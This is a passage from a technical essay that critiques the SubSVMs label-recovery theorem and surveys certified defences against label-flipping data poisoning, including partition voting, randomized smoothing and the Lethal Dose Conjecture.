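8 · (14/20) · 9.0 · cR²/γ² ≈ 50 · cR²/γ².

Even if θ, η and δ were all zero, any tolerance would require cR²/γ² to be below 0.01, or below 0.02 with the original factor of 4. R is never smaller than γ, because the two classes lie at least 2γ apart and have to fit inside the ball, so c must be below 0.01 in the best case. For the ten emails in the opening example, R²/γ² is about 6.8 with the origin midway between the extremes, so c must be below 0.0015. Larger samples don't help, since at s = 85 and r = 33, the largest r permitted, the limit on cR²/γ² falls to about 0.005.

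The error bound is false for any constant c this small. Suppose that one message makes up 1% of all email. A sample of m emails misses it with probability 0.99^m, and a separator can then fit the whole sample with a wide margin and still be wrong on that 1%. If δ is slightly below 0.99^m, a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ must therefore allow an error of 0.01. At that δ, log(1/δ) is about 0.01005m. The bound multiplies this by c/m, and its other part is negligible for large m, so c must be at least 0.995. The last term is then at least 50 at s = 20, about a hundred times too large, and the theorem guarantees nothing for any dataset.

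Published constants are larger still. Shawe-Taylor and Cristianini (1999), in *Further Results on the Margin Distribution*, gave an earlier form of the bound with explicit numbers. For a sample of m examples that a separator fits with margin γ, the error is at most

(2/m) · [ h · log₂(8em/h) · log₂(32m) + a smaller term ], where h is about 65R²/γ².

The theorem requires h to be at most em, where e is the base of natural logarithms. For m = 20, em is about 54 and h is at least 65, so the theorem doesn't apply to samples of 20. In the best case, with γ = R and no wrong labels, the bound falls below one half only with more than 80,000 examples.

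This form of the bound also requires that any misclassified training example have zero probability of being drawn again. Shawe-Taylor and Cristianini's *Margin Distribution and Soft Margin* (1999) explains the proof method, which gives each training example its own extra coordinate and uses it to move any example that misses the margin to the right side. The modified classifier matches the original on all examples outside the sample but may differ on those inside it. SubSVMs draws from a finite dataset, so every example can recur. This gap looks easy to close. In a balanced draw from observed classes of at least 500 examples each, any one example has at most a 0.1% chance of being drawn, so the 20 examples in a sample add at most two percentage points to the error.

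*Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces* (Larsen and Schalburg, 2025) proves a bound whose dependence on the margin and the sample size is the best possible up to constants. The bound takes the share of training examples that lie on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it, and adds terms that shrink as the sample grows. A mislabeled example counts only once in that share, however far it lies on the wrong side, whereas Step 2 gives it a weight of up to 4R²/γ².

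This removes the worst feature of the proof, but two difficulties remain. First, at sample sizes like log ℓ, the terms that shrink as the sample grows are still large. Second, an SVM penalises examples by how far they miss the margin, rather than counting how many miss it, so a few mislabelled examples far from the boundary can pull it across many correctly labelled ones. An adversary who sees the whole dataset can look for such examples.

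### From one SVM to the vote

Even a valid proof that φ is below one half would not show that the vote restores the dataset, because φ is the error of one SVM averaged over all the examples. The last step of the proof requires that, for each example, fewer than half of all possible samples yield an SVM that is wrong on it. *How many classifiers do we need?* (Kim, Theisen and colleagues, 2024) calls the fraction of classifiers that are wrong on a given example the point-wise error rate.

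Suppose φ is 2%. If every example has a 2% chance of a wrong prediction, a large vote gets all of them right. But if the SVMs are always right on 98% of the examples and always wrong on the rest, the vote is wrong on 2% of the dataset, and adding more SVMs doesn't help. Random errors tend to resemble the first case, but an adversary would aim for the second by concentrating the flips in one region.

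The three-group data with only two points in the middle shows that the last step of the proof is wrong, not just incomplete. With one label in 100 flipped, no method can recover the clean labels exactly. Yet about 90% of samples of ten avoid the flipped label, and nearly all of these give an SVM that is wrong on at most two points. The average error is therefore at most about 13%, which by the last step would imply exact recovery.

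A weaker conclusion does follow from a small φ. The vote is wrong on an example only if at least half of the SVMs are wrong on it. If this happens on a share q of the examples, those examples alone contribute at least q/2 to the average error, so

q ≤ 2φ.

This is an instance of Markov's inequality, and both *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote* (2020) and the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) derive it this way. It holds for any number of votes if φ is the average error of the SVMs actually trained. With many votes, that average is close to the expected error of one SVM.

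The factor of two cannot be improved without further information. Kim and colleagues describe a set of classifiers in which 51% always give one label and 49% always give the other. If the majority's label is wrong on every example, the average error is 51% and the vote's error is 100%. Similarly, if all the SVMs are right on 90% of a dataset and 51% of them are wrong on each remaining example, their average error is 5.1% and the vote's error is 10%.

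The whole tolerance depends on φ being below one half, but that requirement alone guarantees very little. At φ = 0.49, the vote may be wrong on 98% of the examples. Relabelling is guaranteed to improve the labels only if 2φ is below ν, but the formula for φ in step 5 adds ν and can never give less than ν. The corrected guarantee therefore allows at least 2ν wrong labels after relabelling, twice as many as before.

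Information about how the classifiers differ can sharpen the limit. Let d be the average share of examples on which two of the SVMs disagree. For two classes, Kim and colleagues quote the limit

q ≤ 4φ − 2d,

which is lower than 2φ whenever d is above φ. With φ = 5% and d = 8%, for example, the vote is wrong on at most 4% of the examples instead of 10%. This makes sense because SVMs that often disagree with each other can't all be making the same mistakes. The learner can measure d without knowing any correct labels, but still needs a limit on φ from somewhere else.

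### A guarantee for small corruption fractions

Laxman and colleagues presented their theorem as the first positive result they knew of on learning classifiers under adversarial label errors. dblp lists their paper only as a preprint, and nobody seems to have published a correction or a reply. Later work on bagging has followed the approach of Jia and colleagues, which does not use margins. Their certificate covers one prediction at a time, whereas relabelling requires a prediction for every example. In *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) therefore calculate how many predictions an adversary can change at once, and derive an upper bound on the number of poisoned examples that ordinary bagging tolerates.

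The clean-sample argument can be combined with Markov's inequality to give a guarantee that does sometimes improve the labels. Suppose that the clean dataset is s-regular at (δ, θ) under uniform sampling, and that SubSVMs also samples uniformly. An SVM trained on s clean labels then has an average error of at most δ + θ. For any given example, wrong labels in the sample raise the probability of a wrong prediction by at most 1 − (1 − ν)^s, the probability that the sample contains any. With many votes, the majority can therefore be wrong only on examples that an SVM trained on clean labels gets wrong with probability at least (1 − ν)^s − 1/2. By Markov's inequality, the share of such examples is at most

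(δ + θ) / ((1 − ν)^s − 1/2).

If each class is a tight group of points, and the two groups are equally large and far apart, ten clean examples are enough for an SVM to classify everything correctly unless all ten come from the same group, which happens 0.2% of the time. By the formula, if 5% of the labels are wrong before the vote, at most about 2% are wrong after it, and if 1% are wrong before, at most 0.5% are wrong after.

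This works only if the clean data is very regular. For a dataset that is 10-regular only at (0.05, 0.02), the formula guarantees only that at most 71% of the labels are wrong after the vote when 5% were wrong before it. The guarantee for samples of ten still ends at a corruption fraction of 6.7%, because half of the samples then contain a wrong label and the denominator reaches zero.

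## What the SubSVMs experiments show

SubSVMs performs much better in experiments than any valid theorem about it guarantees. Laxman and colleagues tested it with up to 37.5% of all labels wrong, whereas the clean-sample guarantee for samples of ten holds only up to 6.7%. In every test, the number of wrong labels was 75% of the size of the smaller class (ρ = 0.75).

The experiments varied the direction of the label flips. A flip can hide a member of the smaller class by giving it the other label, or invent one by relabelling a member of the larger class. A parameter α sets the mix, but the paper defines it in two opposite ways. The text defines α as the share of flips that hit the smaller class, while a diagram and the appendix define it as the share that hit the larger class. The results fit the second definition. At α = 0, ordinary SVMs almost stop predicting the smaller class, as expected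 if the flips had hidden three quarters of its members. So α = 0 means that all flips hide members of the smaller class, and α = 1 means that all flips invent them.

### Two well-separated clusters

The synthetic datasets have 1,000 points each, in 2, 16 or 30 dimensions. The points form two Gaussian clusters whose centres are 2 units apart, with a standard deviation of about 0.32 in every direction, so only about one point in 1,300 falls on the wrong side of the midpoint. Laxman and colleagues removed such points and enforced a margin of 0.2. They used ten values of the minority share β, from 5% to 50%, and five attack directions, and corrupted each combination ten times at random. This produced 1,500 corrupted datasets, with corruption fractions from 3.75% to 37.5%.

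With balanced sampling, a vote among 128 SVMs restored the labels almost perfectly. With uniform sampling, the results were about 60% worse in the worst case and 20% worse on average, which supports the argument for class balancing.

These datasets are about as favourable to voting as data can be. The points in each cluster look much alike, so the SVMs' mistakes are spread fairly evenly, and a low average error does imply a nearly perfect vote. The three groups on a line would have been a harder test.

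### Thirteen datasets from five sources

The 13 standard datasets come from the collection that accompanies LIBSVM, a software library for SVMs. They are not 13 independent tests, because ten of them come from two sources. The sets a1a to a5a are samples of Adult, a collection of census records, and each one's training and test sets add up to the same 32,561 examples. The sets w1a to w5a are samples of what OpenML describes as John Platt's web data, and each adds up to 49,749 examples. The other three are mushrooms, splice (DNA sequences) and svmguide1.

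Laxman and colleagues again made ten random corruptions for each attack direction, but they report only three directions: all flips hiding, all inventing, and an even mix. Each vote had 1,000 SVMs, trained on samples of log² ℓ examples, which is between 48 and 85 here. The SVMs used a kernel, a technique that lets the boundary curve. SubSVMs competed with four other methods:

- a standard SVM with settings tuned on the clean test labels of each dataset
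- a standard SVM with a single group of settings for all datasets, also chosen using test labels
- ordinary bagging of SVMs, with the settings of the first method
- a standard SVM tuned by cross-validation, which means training on part of the observed data and checking predictions on the rest

The first three had an unfair advantage, since a real learner has no clean test labels. SubSVMs used the same fixed settings everywhere.

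SubSVMs was also much faster. Training all 1,000 SVMs took 3 to 8 seconds, averaged over the corruptions. On a5a, SubSVMs took 6 seconds, the first method 1,432 and the cross-validated SVM 3,501. Training an SVM on 6,414 examples takes far longer than training 1,000 SVMs on 77 examples each. The reported times exclude the vote, in which every SVM classifies every example.

### Balanced accuracy

On w1a, a classifier that always predicts the larger class is right 97% of the time. Laxman and colleagues therefore scored the methods by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of the smaller class that a classifier gets right (sensitivity, if the smaller class counts as positive) and the share of the larger class that it gets right (specificity). That classifier's balanced accuracy is 50%. When the classes are equally large, balanced accuracy equals plain accuracy.

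The table gives the balanced accuracy of SubSVMs, followed by that of the SVM tuned on each dataset's test labels.

| Dataset | No flips | Flips invent | Even mix | Flips hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mushrooms | 98% / 100% | 97% / 64% | 98% / 99% | 98% / 62% |
| splice | 86% / 91% | 77% / 57% | 74% / 73% | 79% / 55% |
| svmguide1 | 96% / 97% | 90% / 89% | 93% / 90% | 96% / 50% |
| a1a | 81% / 76% | 79% / 79% | 79% / 63% | 78% / 55% |
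| w1a | 85% / 75% | 79% / 74% | 78% / 64% | 74% / 54% |

Across 13 datasets and three attack directions, SubSVMs beat every competitor by at least five points in 29 of 39 cases. Its advantage was largest when the attack relabeled examples of the smaller class as the larger one. When the flipped labels were split evenly between two classes of similar size, as in the mixed attack on the mushrooms dataset, a single tuned SVM did just as well, even though 36% of the labels were wrong.

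Some of the advantage comes from balanced sampling rather than from handling wrong labels. Balanced samples make a classifier predict the smaller class more often, which raises balanced accuracy. This put SubSVMs ten points ahead on w1a even when no labels were flipped.

Ordinary bagging scored about the same as a single tuned SVM because SVMs trained on full-size samples differ too little for a vote among them to help. Decision trees differ more. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), a random forest, which is a vote among decision trees, lost less than one percentage point of accuracy when 5% to 20% of the labels in two image collections were flipped, while a linear SVM's accuracy fell noticeably. Training SVMs on small samples may give them some of the variety that decision trees already have.

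### How many labels would be wrong after relabelling

Balanced accuracy suits some purposes very well. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend it for choosing the automated judges that measure how often language models misbehave. When one model breaks a rule more often than another, a judge measures the true difference multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, so a judge with a higher balanced accuracy shows the difference more clearly. In one of their examples, 8.3% of responses break the rules. One judge recognises 76% of these and 85% of the acceptable responses, and the other recognises 57% and 92%. The first judge has the higher balanced accuracy, even though the second has the higher plain accuracy.

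Laxman and colleagues define label recovery as producing a dataset with as few wrong labels as possible, so every wrong label counts the same. Their appendix also gives plain accuracies, so readers can compare the error rate after relabelling with the corruption fraction before it. With ρ = 0.75, the corruption fraction is three quarters of the minority share.

| Dataset | Wrong labels before (ν) | SubSVMs' error, trained on flipped labels | SubSVMs' error, trained on clean labels |
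|---|---|---|---|
| mushrooms | 36% | 3% | 2% |
| svmguide1 | 26% | 4–10% | 4% |
| splice | 36% | 21–26% | 14% |
| a1a | 18% | 20–27% | 22% |
| w1a | 2% | 14–25% | 16% |

The ranges cover the three attack directions. The errors are measured on the test sets and used here as a proxy for errors on the training labels, which the paper does not report for these datasets. The proxy should be good for mushrooms, where each SVM is trained on only about 76 of the 6,093 training examples, so nearly all the votes on any training example come from SVMs that were not trained on it. The proxy is less exact for svmguide1, because the smaller class makes up 35% of the training set but half of the test set.

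Relabelling would reduce the number of wrong labels on mushrooms from about 2,200 to about 180. On svmguide1 it would remove most of the errors, and on splice it would remove somewhat more than a quarter of them in the worst direction. On a1a it would slightly increase the number of errors.

Relabelling would make the labels in w1a much worse. The training set has 2,477 examples, 72 of them in the smaller class, and the adversary flips 54 labels. After relabelling, between about 350 and 620 labels would be wrong. In the mixed attack, the plain and balanced accuracies together imply that SubSVMs correctly classifies about 81% of the smaller class and 75% of the larger one. It would therefore assign about 600 members of the larger class to the smaller class, along with 58 of the 72 examples that belong there. The share of smaller-class labels that are correct would fall from 45 out of 72 in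 the observed dataset to fewer than one in ten.

Yet SubSVMs has the best balanced accuracy of the five methods on w1a in all three attack directions. When the attack flips labels from the smaller class to the larger one, SubSVMs reaches 74%, compared with 62.5% for the observed labels. In the other two directions the observed labels do better by this measure too, with about 81% against 78% for the mixed attack, and 99% against 79% when the attack flips labels from the larger class to the smaller one.

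Other samples from the same sources give similar results. On all ten census and web datasets, relabelling would increase the number of wrong labels in every reported direction. A learner who wants a classifier that detects a rare class could still prefer SubSVMs on these datasets, but should not use the SubSVMs' votes to overwrite the labels.

### Regularity predicts where relabelling helps

The last column of the table gives a rough estimate of θ, the error rate of an SVM trained on a small clean sample. The figures are for a vote of SVMs rather than a single one, but by Markov's inequality the average error of the SVMs is at least half the vote's error. The estimate also depends on how the learner weights the examples. Under balanced sampling, the relevant error is 100% minus the balanced accuracy, which changes the figure for a1a from 22% to 19% and the others by at most one percentage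 point.

In these five datasets, relabelling helps when the clean error is below the corruption fraction and hurts when it is above. On mushrooms, 76 clean examples are enough to classify nearly everything correctly, so when the vote disagrees with a label, the label is almost always wrong. On a1a, the vote is wrong on 22% of examples even when every label is correct. Relabelling a clean dataset would therefore replace correct labels with wrong ones, and flipping 18% of the labels does little to change that.

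Mushrooms and splice both have 36% wrong labels, but the flips raise the error by about one percentage point on mushrooms and by 7 to 12 points on splice. This also fits the idea of regularity, since a classifier can learn from samples with fewer correct labels when the classes are easy to tell apart.

On mushrooms, the vote is right on 97% of the test set even though practically every SVM in it learned from wrong labels. When the flips hide the smaller class, 41% of the labels in the observed larger class are wrong, so a balanced sample of 76 contains about 16 wrong labels. The success therefore cannot come from clean samples. The proof was meant to establish, but did not, that SVMs in general have this kind of resistance to wrong labels.

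### Random flips are an easier test

Laxman and colleagues fixed the number and direction of the label flips but randomly chose which examples to flip within each class. Their experiments therefore do not test an adversary who also chooses the examples, a case their guarantee was meant to cover.

Random flips within each class have a convenient property. Let a and b be the shares of wrong labels in the two observed classes, and let the balanced error be 100% minus the balanced accuracy. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, proved that for any classifier

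balanced error on observed labels = (1 − a − b) · (balanced error on clean labels) + (a + b)/2.

In the attack that hides the smaller class of mushrooms, the fractions of wrong labels in the two observed classes are a = 0 and b = 0.41. A classifier with a true balanced error of 2% then has a balanced error of about 22% on the observed labels, and one with 10% has about 26%. Since most labels in each observed class are correct, a + b is below 1, and the classifier with the lower true error always has the lower observed error too. With enough data, a learner can therefore find the classifier with the best balanced accuracy without knowing anything about the flips. Menon and colleagues also give evidence that hardly any other measure has this property. The property fails when an adversary chooses which examples to mislabel. The experiments therefore combine an easy kind of corruption with the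 measure it harms least.

The property doesn't automatically carry over to SVMs, which minimise a penalty for missing the margin rather than the number of mistakes. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2019) shows that with such a penalty, the best classifier for the observed labels may differ from the best one for the clean labels. The two are sure to agree if the penalties for a score and its negative always add up to the same number, but the SVM's penalty doesn't meet this condition.

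Even so, the ordinary SVMs in these experiments separated the classes better than their balanced accuracy suggests. Laxman and colleagues also report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a classifier scores a random member of one class higher than a random member of the other. When the flips hid the smaller class of mushrooms, the cross-validated SVM had a balanced accuracy of 50% but an AUC of 1.00 after rounding. It ranked the mushrooms almost perfectly but put them all in the larger class because its cut-off was in the wrong place. On the other datasets, its AUC was between 0.86 and 0.99. An SVM retrained on SubSVMs' labels had about the same AUC on these datasets, and a slightly lower one on the web data.

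A single SVM with a better cut-off might therefore have matched SubSVMs in many of these tests. Menon and colleagues' result suggests choosing the cut-off with the best balanced accuracy on the observed labels, but Laxman and colleagues did not compare SubSVMs with such an SVM. The tuned SVMs could have shifted their cut-offs through class weights, but they apparently kept one setting per test set, and no single weight suits flips in both directions.

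Label flips chosen by an adversary damage ordinary SVMs much more than random flips do. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2022), in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, trained SVMs on 500 examples from each of five datasets, including splice, and compared random flips with several attacks. One attack searches for labels that tilt the boundary as far as possible. Another starts from single flips and builds groups that do the most harm together. With 20% of the labels flipped, the designed attacks raised the error on clean test data to almost 50%, while the error from random flips hardly reached 30%. In a smaller test on 200 synthetic points with a curved boundary, flipping 10% of the labels raised the error from 2.5% to almost 22%. These attackers knew the training data and the learning algorithm, as the adversary in label recovery does.

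Xiao and colleagues attacked single SVMs, so their results do not show how much an attack would harm SubSVMs. But an adversary allowed 2,203 flips on mushrooms could relabel every poisonous mushroom with a particular odour, if there are no more than 2,203 of them. No sample would then contain a correct label for that group, and nearly all the SVMs could give it the same wrong label.

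## Voting among classifiers trained on separate parts of the data

The random samples that SubSVMs draws overlap, so one wrong label can mislead many of the voting SVMs. With 1,000 samples of 85 from a dataset of 10,000 examples, the average label turns up 8.5 times. If the samples don't overlap, each label affects only one base classifier, and simple counting gives a guarantee. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed a method that works this way:

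1. Split the dataset into separate parts, looking only at the examples and not at their labels.
2. Train one base classifier on each part with its observed labels.
3. Give each example the label that most of the base classifiers predict.

The split has to ignore the labels because flipping a label could otherwise move an example to another part and so affect two base classifiers. Levine and Feizi assign each image to a part by a fixed calculation on its pixels. They also fix the order of the examples and the random seed in training, so that a part with unchanged labels always produces the same classifier.

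Suppose 100 base classifiers vote on an email and "spam" wins 80 to 20. One flipped label can change at most one vote, so it reduces the lead of 60 by at most two. After 30 flips the vote could be tied, but "ok" cannot be ahead. The certificate is therefore half the lead, or one flip fewer in some cases because of the tie-breaking rule. It requires no margin and no assumption about how the base classifiers react to wrong labels.

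Let N be the number of examples in the dataset (ℓ in the earlier formulas) and n the number in each part. If a classifier needs n = 500 examples to be any good and N = 50,000, there are 100 parts. Even a unanimous vote then survives only about 50 flips, or 0.1% of the labels. In general, the largest corruption fraction that a certificate can cover is about

ν = 1/(2n),

however large the dataset is. To cover 1.4% wrong labels, the lowest of the estimates for safety datasets, the parts could have at most 35 examples each. To cover 15%, they could have only three. Random samples of the same size do slightly better on paper (6.7% instead of 5% for samples of ten), because an adversary who knows the split can avoid wasting two flips on one part.

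### From one prediction to a whole dataset

The certificate also holds for examples in the training set, since an example's own label influences only one vote. A learner who knows that at most 25 labels are wrong can identify every example with a lead of more than 50. For these examples, voting on the clean dataset would give the same winner, although, as with bagging, that winner can still be wrong.

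To guarantee that relabelling helps, the learner needs a limit on the average error φ₀ that the base classifiers would have if their parts were clean. The adversary flips νN labels and there are N/n parts, so the flips change at most a share νn of the base classifiers. The vote can be wrong on an example only if a share of at least 1/2 − νn would have been wrong on it anyway. By Markov's inequality, the share of wrong labels after the vote is at most

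φ₀ / (1/2 − νn).

If the data form two tight, equally common groups and each part has ten examples, φ₀ is at most about 0.2%. If 2.5% of the labels are wrong before the vote, at most 0.8% are wrong after it.

The guarantee rarely improves anything when the parts are larger. Even at the most favourable corruption fraction, 1/(4n), the bound is below ν only if φ₀ is below 1/(16n). For this to hold at n = 500, a classifier trained on 500 clean examples must be wrong on fewer than one example in 8,000.

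Certificates for single predictions make the adversary look stronger than it is, because they allow a different set of label flips for each prediction, while a real adversary has to choose one set. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) therefore also calculates how many predictions a single set of flips can change. The method is exact for very wide neural networks but practical for only a few hundred labels.

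### Certificates on image datasets

Before partition voting, the best certificates against label flips came from randomized smoothing. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, consider every noisy version of the training labels that could arise if each label flipped with probability q. In principle, a classifier trained on each version casts a vote, weighted by the probability of that version. If two sets of labels differ in only a few places, their noisy versions are distributed almost identically, so a lopsided vote under one set must have the same winner under the other. With two classes and a share p of the vote for the winner, the prediction survives r flips if

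r ≤ ln(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) · ln(q/(1 − q))).

At q = 0.3, a 99% vote certifies a prediction against only four flipped labels. Certifying it against 1,000 requires the losing side's share to be below about 10⁻²⁹⁵, which is too small to establish by training a sample of classifiers. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid this sampling by using least-squares classifiers, whose output is a weighted sum of the training labels, so a standard inequality can bound the losing side's share directly. Adding more noise relaxes the requirement, to about 1 in 90,000 at q = 0.475, but the classifiers then learn less.

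Their results on MNIST 1/7, which has 13,007 training images of the handwritten digits 1 and 7, show this trade-off. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that are classified correctly with a certificate covering a given number of flips. Raising q from 0.3 to 0.475 increased certified accuracy at 1,000 flips (7.7% of the labels) from 57.3% to 66.7%, but reduced it at a single flip from 94.0% to 72.9%. Always giving the same answer would score 50% at any number of flips. An undefended network was right on only 15% of the test images when Rosenfeld and colleagues attacked it with 1,000 flips. Their classifier used a network trained to recognise the other eight digits.

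Levine and Feizi improved on smoothing partly by letting every base classifier learn from all of the images, with labels only for its own part. This is possible because an adversary who only flips labels leaves the images intact. The table gives the number of flips at which at least half of the test images are still classified correctly and certified.

| Dataset | Training labels | Randomized smoothing | Partition voting |
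|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, all ten digits | 60,000 | fewer than 200 | over 600 (1.0%) |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten classes | 50,000 | 175 (0.35%) | 392 (0.78%) |
| German traffic signs, 43 classes | 39,209 | – | 176 (0.4%) |

If the adversary can also insert and delete images, the base classifiers can no longer share them, and the figure for CIFAR-10 falls to nine insertions or deletions.

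Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, still describe partition voting as the state of the art for images, but found that it fails when labels are scarce. They tested it on Cora-ML, a network of research papers in seven subject areas. With 281 parts, each had four labels on average, too few to cover all seven subjects. With 80 parts, the vote was right on about 40% of the papers, compared with 79% for a single network trained on all the labels. To fix this, they have each base classifier extend its few labels to similar or neighbouring papers before the final training.

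### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjectured in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* that no method can achieve a tolerance much higher than 1/(2n). For a given test example, let n be the smallest number of clean training examples from which some learner predicts its label correctly with a fixed probability, such as 90%. According to the conjecture, an adversary can reduce any learner trained on N examples to guessing by changing, on average, at most a constant times N/n of them. If this is true, partition voting with parts of about n examples is as good as possible apart from a constant factor, because it survives a constant times N/n changes.

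The adversary in the conjecture knows the distribution of the clean data and may both insert and remove examples. It can therefore flip a label by removing an example and inserting it again with another label. The conjecture considers only learners that depend on the data, because otherwise a learner that always answers "spam" would be a counterexample whenever "spam" was right.

The argument for the conjecture compares two possible distributions of labelled data, U and V, under which the example has different labels. Their total variation distance Δ is the largest difference between the probabilities that U and V give to any event. Suppose that newsletters make up 1% of all email and that U and V differ only on whether newsletters are spam. Then Δ is 0.01. By a standard result, one can draw pairs of examples, with one member from U and the other from V, that differ only with probability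 Δ. This has two consequences:

- **Learning takes many examples.** In n such pairs, the chance that any pair differs is at most nΔ. A learner therefore cannot distinguish U from V reliably unless n is on the order of 1/Δ or larger. In the example, it needs about 100 emails to have a good chance of seeing a newsletter.
- **Poisoning takes few changes.** An adversary can replace each of N examples from U by its partner from V. This changes ΔN examples on average, here 1% of the dataset, and the result looks exactly like a genuine sample from V.

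If about 1/Δ examples are also enough for learning, then ΔN is about N/n, as the conjecture states.

Wang and colleagues give proofs for three kinds of task. In the first, each class is a recognisable cluster and the learner only has to match labels to clusters. With 100 equally common classes, this takes on the order of 100 examples, and the adversary can defeat any learner by swapping the labels of two classes, which affects 2% of the data. In the second, the examples have nothing in common, so the learner has to memorise each label. With 100 equally common examples, the adversary removes every copy of the one the learner will be tested on, which is 1% of the data. In the third, each class has a Gaussian distribution and the adversary shifts the examples of one class without changing their labels, which an adversary who can only flip labels can't do.

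The Gaussian proof is incomplete. It shows that learning takes at least on the order of 1/Δ examples for a given number of classes, but the conjecture requires that this many be enough. That number is not enough when an example is almost equally far from two class centres, because distinguishing two nearly identical bell curves takes on the order of 1/Δ² examples.

As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a proof or a refutation of the general conjecture. But a simple example shows that it cannot hold with one constant for every task. Suppose a dataset consists of copies of one email, and each copy independently carries the label "spam" with probability 51%. A learner who has to name the more common label needs about 4,100 clean copies to be right 90% of the time. In a dataset of a million copies, N/n is therefore about 244. Yet the "spam" labels have a lead of about 20,000, so an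 adversary has to flip about 10,000 labels to reverse a simple count. That is 41 times N/n, and with a probability of 50.1% instead of 51% it would be about 410 times. (The conjecture limits the average number of changes, so the adversary could save half of them by attacking only half the time, but this does not close the gap.)

There is more support for the conjecture when the clean labels contain no noise. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2022 theorem by Hanneke and others about an adversary who knows which example the learner will have to label. Let d be the VC dimension of the rules the learner considers, which is the largest number of examples that these rules can label in every possible way. If one of the rules fits the clean data perfectly and the adversary corrupts a share ν of the data, the lowest error rate a learner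 can guarantee is on the order of dν. Corrupting a share of about 1/d is therefore enough to make learning fail. Learning such rules to a fixed error rate takes on the order of d clean examples, so this threshold agrees with the conjecture.

For noisy labels, Chornomaz and colleagues proved that the error above the unavoidable minimum is on the order of √(dν), apart from logarithmic factors. The square root appears even when all the examples are copies of one email. Let ν = 1%, and suppose the learner almost always answers "spam" when 60% of the labels are "spam" and almost never when 40% are. Divide the range between 40% and 60% into ten steps of two percentage points. The learner's probability of answering "spam" must change by about ten points across at least one step. If the true share lies in the middle of that step, the adversary can move it one point to either end. By always moving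 the share away from the correct label, which it knows, the adversary gains an advantage of about √ν, or 10%.

### What this means for regular data

An r-regular dataset needs at most about r clean examples for a fairly accurate classifier, so r can serve as the size of the parts. If r stays the same as the dataset grows, partition voting tolerates a constant corruption fraction, such as 5% for r = 10. If r grows like log N, the tolerance shrinks like 1/log N:

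| Size of parts | N = 10,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 5% |
| log N | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| log² N | 0.6% | 0.26% |

If the conjecture is true, no learner can have a tolerance better than a constant times 1/log N on noise-free data that needs log N examples to learn. Laxman and colleagues' claimed tolerance of nearly one half for such data then cannot hold for every example. Because the conjecture covers all learners, using base classifiers that withstand some errors would improve the tolerance by at most a constant factor.

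But the conjecture concerns the hardest example rather than the average one. Suppose a dataset consists of 20 equally large groups, each with its own label that can't be inferred from the others. A learner needs about 45 clean examples to have a 90% chance of seeing a given group. By flipping 2.5% of all labels, an adversary can make half the labels in one group wrong. If the adversary chooses the group after finding out which example the learner must label, the learner can only guess. An adversary who corrupts a dataset has to choose the group in advance, and the labels in the other 19 groups stay correct. The conjecture therefore limits the share of labels that a method gets right much less severely than it limits exact recovery, which fails if the labels of even one group can't be recovered.

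This also helps to explain why SubSVMs succeeded on the mushrooms dataset, where 36% of the labels were wrong even though the formula 1/(2n) gives a limit of only 0.7% for samples of 76. The random flips were not concentrated in any group.

If the conjecture is roughly right for a task, the way to tolerate more flips is to learn from fewer examples. Wang and colleagues tested this by training the base classifiers on altered copies of the images as well as the originals. On CIFAR-10, the classifiers needed half as many images for the same accuracy, which allowed twice as many parts and roughly doubled the number of changes the vote withstood. On the traffic signs, that number more than tripled. Changing the voting scheme achieved less. In an earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), base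 classifiers shared some of their data according to a fixed plan, which raised the proportion of certified test images by up to 3 or 4 percentage points.

### Counting the flips that each classifier withstands

The ordinary certificate assumes that one wrong label is enough to change a base classifier's vote. This is far too pessimistic for the dataset of a million copies of one email. If the learner splits the data into ten parts and each base classifier predicts the majority label in its part, the certificate for a unanimous vote is about five flips. But "spam" leads by about 2,000 labels in each part, so changing one vote takes about 1,000 flips and changing half of them takes about 5,000. Without a split, reversing the majority takes 10,000. Splitting the data therefore makes this prediction easier to attack, even though the ordinary certificate grows with the number of parts.

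*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) introduces EnsembleCert, a method that takes this resistance into account. For each base classifier and each class, it requires the smallest number of label flips that would make the classifier predict that class. It then finds the combination of changed votes that lets a rival overtake the winner with the fewest flips. Suppose ten classifiers vote 9 to 1, ties go to the current winner, and each vote takes 20 flips to change. The adversary has to change five votes, so the prediction survives 99 flips instead of the four in the ordinary certificate. Mohgaonkar and colleagues prove that, when there are several classes, it is enough to compare the winner with each rival separately, which a program can do quickly.

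Finding out how many label flips a single classifier withstands is harder. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) proved that calculating a dataset's exact resistance to label flips is NP-complete even for linear classifiers, and gave upper and lower bounds instead. Sabanayagam and colleagues rely on the fact that an infinitely wide neural network, trained in a certain way, makes the same predictions as an SVM with a particular similarity measure. They turn the adversary's problem into an integer program, which is exact but slow because every flip changes the weights the SVM gives its training examples.

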